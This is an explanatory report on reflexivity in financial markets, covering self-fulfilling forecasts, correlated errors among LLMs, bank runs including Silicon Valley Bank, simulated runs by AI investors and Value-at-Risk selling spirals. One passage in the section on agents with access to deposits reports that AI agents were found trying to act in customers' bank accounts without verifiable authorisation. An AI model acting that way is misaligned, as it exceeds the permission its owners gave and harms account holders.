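# Reflexivity in finance and its lessons for AI systems that forecast and steer markets

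## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Reflexivity in finance means that beliefs about a market change the market, and the changed market then changes the beliefs. Investors who expect a share to rise buy it, which pushes the price up. When depositors expect a bank to fail, they take their money out and bring the bank closer to failing. Economists and sociologists have studied such loops for about a century, and AI systems are now part of them as forecasters and traders. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) describes trading systems that put the same question to several large language models (LLMs, AI models that are trained on text and use language to reason and act) and combine the answers into a decision to buy or sell.

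If a newspaper reports a 30% chance that a particular bank will fail by Friday, some depositors withdraw their savings as a precaution, the bank has to sell assets to pay them, and the chance of failure is no longer 30%. A weather forecast, by contrast, does not change the chance of rain. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, draw the same distinction between roulette, where a bet has no effect on the wheel, and poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. They argue that risk managers treat markets as roulette, which does little harm on quiet days but fails in a crisis, when risk management matters most.

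*Forecasts and Reactivity* (2014) compared the errors of weather forecasts with those of forecasts for the stock and art markets. Weather forecasts became more accurate over time, but the market forecasts did not, despite far more data and better techniques. One possible reason is that people react to market forecasts and so change the outcome. Another is that companies, tastes and rules change, while the physics of the atmosphere stays the same.

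A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's reactions to it make the outcome more likely, and self-defeating if their reactions make it less likely. The bank forecast is self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that traffic forecasts can be self-defeating, because drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up.

### Morgenstern, Merton and Soros

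In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. He concluded that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. Many of his contemporaries hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Morgenstern thought this was futile.

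The sociologist Merton (1948) named the self-fulfilling case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten more depositors, and the rumour comes true. For Merton, the prophecy has to be false at the start, and this bank would have survived for years without the rumour. The falsehood is hard to detect afterwards because whoever spread the rumour can point to the bank's closure as proof. Merton called this a "reign of error". He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

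The investor George Soros, who had studied under the philosopher Karl Popper, did much to popularize the term reflexivity in finance and set out his theory in a 1987 book, *The Alchemy of Finance*. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, starts from two propositions: people's views of a situation they take part in are always partial or distorted, and those views change the situation through what people do. Believing that it is raining has no effect on the rain, but lenders' beliefs can change house prices. Lenders treat the value of a house as independent of how much credit is available, but easier credit raises house prices, higher prices reduce defaults, and fewer defaults seem to confirm that the lending was safe. When credit tightens, the process reverses, and prices fall faster than they rose because borrowers have to sell.

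Economists were mostly unimpressed. *The World on a String* (Skidelsky 2001) quotes Rudi Dornbusch of MIT, who in 1998 called Soros's ideas "at best an incoherent rendition of some common themes". Robert Solow, also of MIT, doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations, the standard tool for modelling quantities that determine one another. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agreed that Solow had a point, but no longer thought the theory was so easy to dismiss.

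The more damaging complaint is that the theory is too loose to test. Soros allows for both self-correcting and self-reinforcing loops, and says a self-reinforcing loop may stop at any time, so almost any path of prices fits the theory. He concedes much of this, writing that nobody has rigorously analysed the loops and that, by Popper's standards, both his theory and the orthodox theory he opposes are pseudo-scientific.

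*Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science* (Beinhocker, 2013) tries to tighten the definition of reflexivity. In a reflexive system, agents sense and act on their environment and revise their own models of it as events unfold, in a setting complex enough that they often revise them wrongly. A thermostat senses and acts on the temperature of a room, but Beinhocker does not count it as reflexive because its rule never changes. He includes artificial systems, so a trading program that retrains on prices it has helped to move can qualify. He also disputes that reflexivity makes economics untestable, since some regularities, such as the pattern of large price swings, are stable enough to check against data.

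### When a forecast stays correct

Let p be the published probability that a bank will fail, and let f(p) be the probability that it fails once everyone has read the forecast and reacted. The forecast is correct if p = f(p), which makes p a fixed point of f.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a fixed point always exists if f is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's argument with a square that has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. This answers Morgenstern in principle, since a public forecast can influence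 the outcome and still come true, but it doesn't show how a forecaster would find the right number.

If a bank's probability of failure is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast, the bank has a 20% chance of failing when the forecast is zero, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds half a point to the real risk. A forecaster who starts at 0 sees that such banks fail 20% of the time and revises the forecast to 0.2, but this raises the risk to 0.3. Revising the forecast to 0.3 raises the risk to 0.35, and the next two revisions raise it to 0.375 and 0.3875. Each revision halves the remaining error, so the forecasts approach the fixed point of 0.4, where the forecast equals the risk (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4). The feedback also magnifies bad news. If loan losses raise the starting risk from 0.2 to 0.25, the fixed point moves from 0.4 to 0.5, an increase twice as large as the original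 shock.

Repeated revision works for any straight line whose slope is between −1 and 1, and the slope of f here is 0.5. Researchers in performative prediction, the machine-learning study of predictions that influence their own outcomes, have proved a similar condition for repeatedly retrained models.

A negative slope describes a self-defeating forecast. Suppose that a warning prompts the central bank to step in, so that f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Starting again from 0, the forecasts run 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375, alternating above and below 0.4 and getting closer to it each time, until they too settle there. Four in ten of each forecaster's banks now fail, as predicted, so the two forecasters cannot be distinguished by accuracy alone, even though the first has doubled the failure rate from 0.2 and the second has cut it by a third from 0.6.

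The swings may not die out if the reaction is stronger. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

Bank runs give a different, S-shaped curve, which can cross the diagonal three times. When few people expect failure, a slightly gloomier forecast changes little, because the bank can pay the few who withdraw. Small changes in the forecast matter much more in the middle of the range, then matter little again once nearly everyone expects failure. With f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³), the crossings lie at about 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94. Forecasts that start at 0.45 fall (0.43, 0.41, 0.38, 0.34) towards 0.06, while forecasts that start at 0.55 rise (0.57, 0.59, 0.62, 0.66) towards 0.94. A forecast of exactly 0.5 would also be correct, but the curve is steeper than the diagonal there, so after any small change the forecasts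 move further away from 0.5. The same bank, with the same loans, can therefore be fairly safe or almost certain to fail, depending on where expectations begin.

### Risk from inside the market

The steep middle of the S-curve reflects strategic complementarity, a situation in which an action becomes more worthwhile as more people take it. For example, a depositor at a weak bank gains little by withdrawing early if the others stay, but may lose savings by staying if the others withdraw.

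Danielsson and Shin use the term endogenous risk for risk that market participants create by reacting to one another, as opposed to shocks from outside. They illustrate it with the Millennium Bridge in London, which opened on 10 June 2000 and began to sway violently within moments. A walker pushes sideways with a force of only about 25 newtons, and the pushes of thousands of people walking at random should cancel out. But when the deck moved, everyone adjusted their footing at the same time, which moved it further. In later tests, the engineers found that the sway grew only slightly with up to 156 walkers, but sharply when ten more joined. With a large enough crowd on a moving bridge, a thousand strangers were almost certain to fall into step, though the chance would be close to zero if each walked independently.

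In markets people react to prices, and borrowed money strengthens the reaction. Leverage is investing with borrowed money, which multiplies gains and losses on the investor's own capital. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own, borrows $90 million and buys $100 million of bonds. If the bonds lose 5%, the fund has lost half its capital. To return to $10 of bonds for every $1 of its own, it has to sell $45 million of the remaining $95 million. Its lender may force the sale with a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral after a leveraged position loses value.

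The harm from the sale depends on liquidity, the ease with which a holder can sell an asset quickly without moving its price. When liquidity is good, other investors absorb the $45 million with little effect on the price, but when it is poor, the forced selling becomes a fire sale, pushing prices below what patient buyers would pay. The lower price then reduces the capital of every other leveraged fund that holds the same bonds, and some of those funds have to sell too.

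### Copying, shared models and shared constraints

Traders who all sell on the same morning may be copying one another, relying on the same model, or obeying the same rule. The trades look alike to an outside observer, but each cause needs a different remedy.

Herding means following others' actions instead of one's own information. A trader sees rivals selling, assumes that they know something, and sells as well.

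Monoculture arises when many institutions rely on the same or similar models, data or suppliers, so that their errors coincide even if they don't watch one another. Zhang collected daily calls on large US-listed stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, asking each model separately. In calm markets, when all three models gave a call on the same stock, all three calls were to buy 97% of the time.

A shared constraint can make even traders who disagree trade the same way. Danielsson and Shin report that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK authorities suspended a test for several weeks that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. When shares fell again in 2002, the regulator weakened the test to prevent forced sales. An insurer close to failing it would have had to sell shares whatever it thought they were worth. VoxEU's *Modelling financial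 turmoil through endogenous risk* describes the general problem as a fallacy of composition, in which a step that makes one institution sounder can weaken the others.

Hiding trades from rivals would reduce herding but not monoculture. A wider choice of models would reduce monoculture, but insurers with different views of the market would still sell under the same solvency rule. Value-at-Risk limits, which cap a bank's estimated losses, combine two causes, a shared constraint and similar models for estimating the loss.

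### How many independent models is a group worth?

The extent of a monoculture is measurable. Suppose that N models make errors of similar size and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The effective number of independent models, that is, how many fully independent models the group is worth, is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing averages of independent and correlated errors. If n errors are independent, the variance of their average (a measure of its spread) is 1/n of the variance of a single error. For N correlated errors, the fraction is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for n gives the formula. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Kish in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information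 from Dependent Sources*, applied the same reasoning to sources of information and found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding judges with the same average correlation, ρ, would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, here about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of similar skill. In a market, correlated errors can also lead to correlated trades that push the price the same way, so a low effective number matters even to a firm that uses only one model.

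LLM forecasts of real events may be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates their shared bias, because two forecasters who both answer 50% miss by the same amount whatever the outcome, even if their reasoning was unrelated. All three models are also old now, but newer ones may not be more diverse, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites findings that errors are more correlated among more capable models.

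## The Silicon Valley Bank run of 2023 and simulated runs by AI investors

Banks promise depositors their money back at any time, but invest most of it in loans and bonds that take years to pay off. This works as long as only a few depositors want cash at once. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig built the standard model of what happens when many do in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). A run in their model doesn't require a false rumour about the bank, as it does in Merton's parable. Depositors who know the true state of the bank can still ruin it if each expects the others to withdraw.

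### One bank, two outcomes

Suppose that 100 depositors have each put $1 into a bank. The bank's loans will bring in $110 if it holds them to the end, but only $80 if it sells them today. Each depositor can either take out $1 now or wait and share what the loans eventually pay. (The original model also has depositors who need their cash early for personal reasons, but the logic of the run does not depend on them.)

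Every dollar the bank raises today costs it 110/80 = $1.375 of future income. If W depositors withdraw, the remaining 100 − W share 110 − 1.375W, so each of them gets

(110 − 1.375W) / (100 − W)

| Depositors who withdraw | Payment to each depositor who stays |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.10 |
| 20 | $1.03 |
| 26 | $1.003 |
| 27 | $0.998 |
| 40 | $0.92 |
| 60 | $0.69 |
| 80 | $0 |

Staying and withdrawing pay the same when W is 26.7, so a depositor should withdraw only if they expect at least 27 others to do so. After 80 withdrawals the bank has sold everything, and the last 20 people in the queue get nothing.

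If everyone stays, each depositor gets $1.10, and nobody gains by leaving. If everyone runs, 80 people get $1 and 20 get nothing, an average of 80 cents. Even then, nobody gains by staying, because anyone who stayed alone would get nothing. A forecast of a run and a forecast of calm are therefore both fixed points.

### How private information selects an outcome

Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't determine which of the two outcomes occurs. Anything that makes depositors expect a run can cause one, so the model gives no probability of a run. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner derived that probability in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005). In their model, the quality of the bank's investments varies, and each depositor receives a private signal of that quality with a small error that differs from person to person.

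A depositor with a bad enough signal will withdraw whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly better signal would gain a few cents by staying if everybody stayed, but she knows that some of the others probably have worse signals and will leave, which is enough to wipe out her gain, so she withdraws too. The same reasoning then applies to people with slightly better signals than hers, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from signals so good that staying is best even if others run. The two lines of reasoning meet at one threshold, below which depositors withdraw and above which they stay.

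This simple argument works as long as each withdrawal makes leaving more attractive to everyone else. Goldstein and Pauzner needed a harder proof because once a bank runs out of cash, extra withdrawals only lengthen the queue. The result holds even if the signals are almost exact, because a depositor at the threshold still can't tell whether her signal is higher or lower than most, and so can't be sure how many others will leave.

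The threshold is higher than the point at which the investments stop being worth holding. Banks between the two points fail even though they would have repaid everyone if the depositors had waited.

### Panic or bad loans?

Economists have long disagreed about whether runs are panics that destroy sound banks or responses to losses that would have destroyed the banks anyway. The remedy depends on the answer, because emergency loans can stop a panic but only postpone the failure of a bank that cannot repay its debts.

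Long-run evidence favours the second view. In *Failing Banks* (2024), Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner followed US banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that failures usually came after rising losses and a growing dependence on expensive funding. Ordinary accounting data therefore predicted many of them. Runs were common before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, but most of the banks that failed in them were already weak. The money later recovered from their assets was often too little to suggest that they had been sound.

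A link between runs and weak banks doesn't rule out panic. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, runs also happen only when the investments look poor, yet some of the banks would have survived without the run. To tell whether panic caused a failure, we need to know whether the bank could have repaid everyone if nobody had rushed to withdraw. Low recoveries suggest that it could not, but they may also reflect low sale prices for loans that few buyers understand.

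### Two days in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that backed them. Its deposits roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. Between early 2022 and early 2023, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 4.5%. New bonds now paid much more interest, so the old ones lost value. By the end of 2022, the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, a loss nearly as large as its entire equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its capital as long as it did not sell the bonds.

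About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, by value, were uninsured. US deposit insurance covered up to $250,000 per depositor, and many start-ups kept all their cash, including payroll money, in one account.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The plan was meant to make the bank safer, but customers also took it as a sign that the losses were real. Venture capital firms advised the companies they had invested in to move their money. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for, or were expected to ask for, another $100 billion on 10 March. Together these were more than four-fifths of all deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, the largest US bank to fail, took about ten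 days to withdraw some $17 billion.

On 12 March the US authorities promised to repay all depositors in full, including the uninsured. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans against their bonds at face value, even though the bonds' market price had fallen. This is like lending the bank in the worked example the full value of its loans so that it does not have to sell them for $80.

Whether Silicon Valley Bank was solvent before the run depends partly on what its depositors would have done. If they had left their money there at little or no interest, its old bonds could have covered its debts over time. If they had demanded the new market rates, the bank would have paid more in interest than its bonds earned, and the hidden loss would have become a real one. The bank's value therefore depended on depositors' willingness to keep their money there at low rates, and each had reason to be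 less willing if the others were leaving.

In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru estimated the unrecorded losses of US banks. They found that about a tenth of banks had larger losses than Silicon Valley Bank and about a tenth had less capital, but only 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. Losses on its bonds made the bank vulnerable, but many banks with larger losses survived because their depositors had less reason to run.

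Its depositors were also unusually well connected. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), J. Anthony Cookson and four co-authors found that a listed US bank's share price tended to fall further during the run if people had tweeted about the bank more often beforehand. This held even after they allowed for each bank's bond losses and uninsured deposits, and those two weaknesses did more damage at banks with more Twitter exposure. Hour by hour, heavier discussion of a bank preceded losses in its shares. The price reaction was stronger when negative tweets came from people in the start-up community, who were likely to be depositors.

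The hourly timing makes it less likely that tweets only reflected what had already happened. But the main results concern share prices, which measure investors' fears about withdrawals rather than the withdrawals themselves. The study also did not randomize which banks drew attention on Twitter, and banks that attract many tweets may also have customers who would have withdrawn their money quickly without Twitter.

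### Replacing the investors with AI

The people who withdrew their money from Silicon Valley Bank read the news, talked to one another and decided for themselves. *Ex Machina*, a paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues first circulated in 2025, tests what happens when AI systems make the decision instead. Its setting is a mutual fund, which pools investors' money and lets them redeem their shares for cash. A rush to redeem can damage a fund in much the same way as a run damages a bank.

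The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty never redeem, and the other 30 choose at the same moment whether to redeem for a payment of 1 or stay. To raise 1 in cash, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25. Whatever remains earns a return of 2θ, where θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the fund's investments. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

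At θ = 0.55, this setup is the worked example at half the size. Holding the assets yields 1.10 per share, and redeeming becomes the better choice once 13.3 of the 50 investors leave, equivalent to 26.7 out of 100. When θ is below 0.5, the investments lose money and redeeming is best for everyone. When θ is above about 0.77, staying is best even if all the other active investors redeem. Between these values, "all stay" and "all redeem" are both stable outcomes.

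Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to repeat actions that were rewarded. For each level of θ, the program keeps one score for redeeming and one for staying. After each round, it updates the score of the action it took, weighting the old score 90% and the new payoff 10%. It chooses almost at random at first and later nearly always picks the action with the higher score, making about 100,000 random choices over 500,000 rounds.

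The other investors were copies of an LLM, DeepSeek's R1-0528. Each copy received a description of the game, including the payoff formula, and answered once without seeing the others' answers. The researchers chose this model because they could read its full written reasoning. They used a separate LLM to sort that reasoning by what each copy expected the others to do.

In the simplest version, with θ known and the return certain, both kinds of investor behaved sensibly at the extremes of θ. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched at θ = 0.558, redeeming below it and staying above it. This is the best rule for an investor who thinks each of the other 29 is equally likely to redeem or stay, and who therefore expects about 14.5 redemptions. At θ = 0.55, staying is worthwhile only up to 13.3 redemptions, but at θ = 0.57 it is worthwhile up to 16.5.

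### The hot stove effect

The Q-learning investors did much worse once the fund could default. In this version, the investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is still 2θ, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before. But in the main simulations the Q-learning investors redeemed at almost every level of θ, including levels at which staying was clearly better.

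If θ = 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 1.6 on average, while redeeming pays a certain 1. If an investor's score for staying is 1.6, one default lowers it to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94, which is below the score for redeeming. The chance that five given rounds all end in default is about 1 in 3,000, but such a streak is very likely to occur at some point in a training run this long. The investor then redeems, receives 1, and no longer finds out what staying would have paid.

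A random choice to stay can correct the mistake. If the others are still invested, one successful round brings the score back to 1.05. But if the other 29 have left, staying pays only 1.31 in a successful round, which raises the score to just 0.98. Random choices also become rarer as training goes on. At θ = 0.8, most of the simulated groups first learned to stay and later drifted back to redeeming. Groups that learned faster from new results drifted back sooner.

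Psychologists and management researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Much related research on trading and pricing algorithms is about programs that learn to collude for higher profits. But *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the programs here coordinated on an outcome that was worse for all of them.

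The size of the effect depends on how bad a default is. When Anand and colleagues raised the payoff in a default from 0 to 0.75 and kept the average return the same, the point at which investors switched to staying fell by about 0.2, and investors no longer redeemed where staying was always better. If the program kept making random choices at a constant rate, good results could also offset the bad ones. Anand and colleagues consider that unrealistic, because experimenting costs real money. Even so, the excessive redemptions are partly due to a design choice about when the program stops exploring.

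### Why identical models disagreed

Default risk made almost no difference to the LLM investors. Their written reasoning shows that they calculated the average return and compared it with the certain payment. At θ = 0.55, their average estimate of the break-even number of redemptions was 13.6, close to the correct 13.3. At most other values of θ, they got it exactly right.

In the middle range, the copies disagreed about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to settle on the outcome that was best for all, and stayed. Others expected everyone to play safe, assumed each investor was equally likely to stay or redeem, or looked only at the worst case. At θ = 0.55, all the copies in this second group redeemed. As θ rose, more copies became optimistic and fewer redeemed.

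This is surprising, since every copy was the same model with the same instructions, and the researchers had set the randomness of its answers to the minimum. But tiny numerical differences between runs remained. They had little effect on questions with one right answer, but in the middle range the game has two right answers, and the instructions gave no reason to prefer either. A small difference early in the reasoning could therefore change the conclusion. This shows that copies of the same model won't always behave the same way, at least when neither answer is clearly favoured. Experiments on LLM traders later in this report bear on how far this applies to markets.

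Fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming when the researchers removed every reference to funds and money and called the options "Action A" and "Action B". They suspect that training on human feedback has made the model more cautious when money is involved. A version written as an everyday story, without formulas, gave roughly the same results as the original.

### What private signals changed

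The researchers then hid θ and gave each investor its own noisy estimate, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's theoretical model. The LLM copies now reasoned the same way. In the round the researchers analysed at θ = 0.55, all 30 assumed that the others would redeem if their signals fell below a threshold. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, but only because their signals differed.

Some copies explicitly identified the problem as a "global game", the economists' name for this kind of model. Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement in the earlier version shows that the LLM was not just repeating textbook solutions. That argument is weaker here, because this version has a single textbook solution and the copies reached it.

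Agreement among the investors also did not make the fund safe. With these numbers, the theoretical threshold is about θ = 0.57, but the investments are worth holding once θ reaches 0.5. If θ is 0.55 and the signals are nearly exact, the theory predicts that all 30 investors will redeem, even though the fund would have paid them 10% more for waiting. The LLM investors followed this theory closely, whereas some of them had stayed in the fund when they had no private signals. The signals made the group easier to predict, which helps a supervisor, but at some levels of θ they also made a full run more likely.

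For the Q-learning investors, nearly exact signals made little difference when there was no default risk. Noisier signals led to more redemptions than theory predicts, because investors with bad signals left and reduced the payoff for the rest. But since investors received different signals, they did not all leave together, and the group settled on partial redemptions.

The experiment isolates the effect of how an AI investor makes decisions, which would be very hard to do with real market data. It can't show how likely AI-driven runs are. All the investors choose at once, so they can't see others withdrawing or read about it on Twitter, as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did. The LLM investors know the exact cost of a forced sale, which real depositors do not. The Q-learning investors play the same game hundreds of thousands of times, while a real fund may face a serious run once, if at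 all. The main results come from groups of a single kind of AI. Anand and colleagues leave mixed groups and LLMs that learn from experience to future work.

### Agents with access to deposits

The nearest real counterpart to these simulated investors is an AI agent that can move money out of its owner's bank account. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed what banks had already seen and what he feared from such agents in a speech on 16 November 2026 on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*.

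Major banks have reportedly found AI agents trying to take actions in customers' accounts, and could not verify that the customers had authorised them. Charles (2026) notes in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* that Barr did not name the banks. The quoted passages also leave out how many attempts there were, whether any succeeded, and whether the agents were trying to move deposits. They describe a problem of identity and consent, but do not describe a bank run.

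Barr raised the possibility of a run by AI agents, which could detect that another bank pays more interest, or that their owner's bank looks weak, and move the money at once. He said this might produce "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks and regulators to respond. He also warned that traders who use a few similar models could react to news in the same way, but EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) adds that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system. The worries it lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings, so the figure is weak evidence about bank runs.

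Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, also use a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe, because AI systems process information quickly, rely on common data and have reason to act when others do. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, the economist Simon Johnson said he expected deposits to leave within seconds once AI systems spotted a weakness, according to an AI-written summary from Citizen Portal, *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025). By contrast, Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and to the fact that most depositors rarely move their money.

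Inertia can protect the bank in the worked example. If only 20 of the 100 depositors ever pay attention to the bank's condition, it is safe from a run because it can lose all 20 and still pay the others $1.03 each, but it is not safe if 60 pay attention. Inertia also protects the fund in *Ex Machina*. With 30 active investors, a run is possible for θ between 0.5 and about 0.77, but with 10, the range is only 0.5 to 0.53 by the paper's formula. Agents that watch their owners' banks around the clock would turn passive depositors into active ones. This is a more basic change than the extra speed, and it could make banks more fragile even if each agent reasoned perfectly and no two agents used the same model.

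### What deposit insurance can do

Diamond and Dybvig's remedy was deposit insurance. If the government guarantees each depositor's $1, staying pays at least as much as leaving, however many others withdraw. Depositors no longer have to guess what the others will do, so the run does not start. If the bank's loans are sound, the guarantee costs nothing. An AI agent that compared the payoffs correctly would leave an insured deposit in the bank.

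Deposit insurance works only for the money it covers, which was a small part of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank. It does not cover mutual funds like the one in *Ex Machina*. Insuring every deposit in full would remove more of the reason to run, but large depositors would then have little reason to avoid reckless banks, and the insurer would bear the losses. In a 2023 report on reform, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation favoured a compromise, with much higher limits for the accounts that businesses use for payments such as wages. Agents might achieve something similar without changing the law by spreading a company's cash over many banks so that each deposit stays under the limit.

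Deposit insurance doesn't prevent withdrawals caused by the other trigger that Barr named, a higher interest rate elsewhere. If another bank pays more, an agent has as much reason to move insured money as uninsured money. A bank with old, low-interest bonds would then have to match the higher rate or sell the bonds at a loss. Silicon Valley Bank would have faced the same choice, though more slowly, even if every deposit had been insured.

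A central bank can make emergency loans to replace the money that depositors withdraw, but the borrowing bank must first hand over bonds or other loans as security. Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared enough security, and it ran out of time after trying to move more to the Federal Reserve on the evening of 9 March, during a run that lasted two days. In a run that lasts minutes, the security would have to be in place beforehand, or the bank would need the power to pause withdrawals, much as exchanges halt trading.

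## Value-at-Risk limits and the crisis of 1998

A bank may have to sell assets even if no depositors withdraw money, because regulators, lenders and its own managers limit the losses it can risk. Many of these limits use Value-at-Risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has a set chance, such as 99%, of not exceeding over a set period. The estimate usually comes from recent prices. When prices swing more widely, VaR rises and banks at their limits have to sell, which can widen the swings further.

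### From an estimate to a capital rule

If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, the formula is

VaR = z × σ × A

where A is the value of the portfolio and σ (sigma) is the volatility of its returns, meaning their standard deviation over the period. The multiplier z depends on the chosen probability. For 99% it is 2.326, because a normally distributed return falls more than 2.326 standard deviations below its average only 1% of the time. A $100 million portfolio with a ten-day volatility of 4% therefore has a ten-day VaR of 2.326 × 0.04 × $100 million, or $9.3 million.

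VaR does not measure how bad the remaining 1% of outcomes could be. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) points out that an asset with a VaR of $1 million might lose at most $1.1 million, or it might lose $100 million.

VaR entered international bank regulation in 1996, when the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against losses from market prices. Under the conditions in the committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), a bank had to calculate VaR every day, at 99% confidence and for a ten-day price move, using at least one year of data. Its capital had to cover the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average daily VaR over the past sixty business days.

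Some banks objected that their models were precise enough to make the factor of three unnecessary. The Committee replied that extreme price moves are more common than the bell curve implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that models miss exceptional events. It also knew that a short run of data from a calm period could produce a very low estimate of risk. It did not list the possibility that banks would move prices by reacting to their own models. National supervisors had until the end of 1997 to apply the rule, and its first serious test came within a year of that deadline.

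### How a limit can set off a spiral

Suppose a trading firm has $10 million in capital and a $100 million position, and has to keep its ten-day VaR at or below its capital. At a volatility of 4%, its VaR is $9.3 million, which is within the limit. Volatility then rises to 5%, which raises VaR to $11.6 million. The largest position the firm can now hold is 10 / (2.326 × 0.05) = $86 million, so it has to sell $14 million.

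If each $1 million sold lowers the price by 0.1%, this sale lowers it by 1.4%. The firm loses $1.2 million on the $86 million it still holds, and its capital falls to $8.8 million. That supports a position of only $75.6 million, so it has to sell again. (For simplicity, the firm sells at the price before each fall.)

| Round | Sale ($m) | Fall in price | Loss on the rest ($m) | Capital left ($m) |
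|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 1.4% | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 0.9% | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.3% | 0.2 | 7.5 |

The firm sells about $34 million in total. The rise in volatility causes the first $14 million of sales, and the firm's own selling causes the rest.

The size of each sale relative to the one before it is

m = λ × A × (L − 1)

where λ (lambda) is the fall in price per $1 million sold, A is the position left after the earlier sale, in millions, and L is the leverage that the limit allows, here 8.6. Each dollar of losses reduces the permitted position by $8.60, while the position itself has shrunk by only $1, so the firm has to sell another $7.60. After the first sale, m is 0.001 × 86 × 7.6 = 0.65. The sales shrink when m is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

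If a second firm holds the same position under the same limit, each round of selling moves the price twice as far, so m starts at 1.3. Each firm sells $14 million, then $18 million, then another $18 million, and loses about three-quarters of its capital before the positions become small enough for the spiral to fade. Neither firm took more risk than the first did when it was alone, so a supervisor who examined either one separately would have expected it to lose about a quarter of its capital.

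Patient buyers weaken the spiral by keeping λ low. Rising volatility strengthens it, since falling prices push up the next VaR estimate and lower L again. The loop also works in reverse. If volatility falls to 3%, the original firm can hold $143 million, and buying the extra $43 million pushes the price up.

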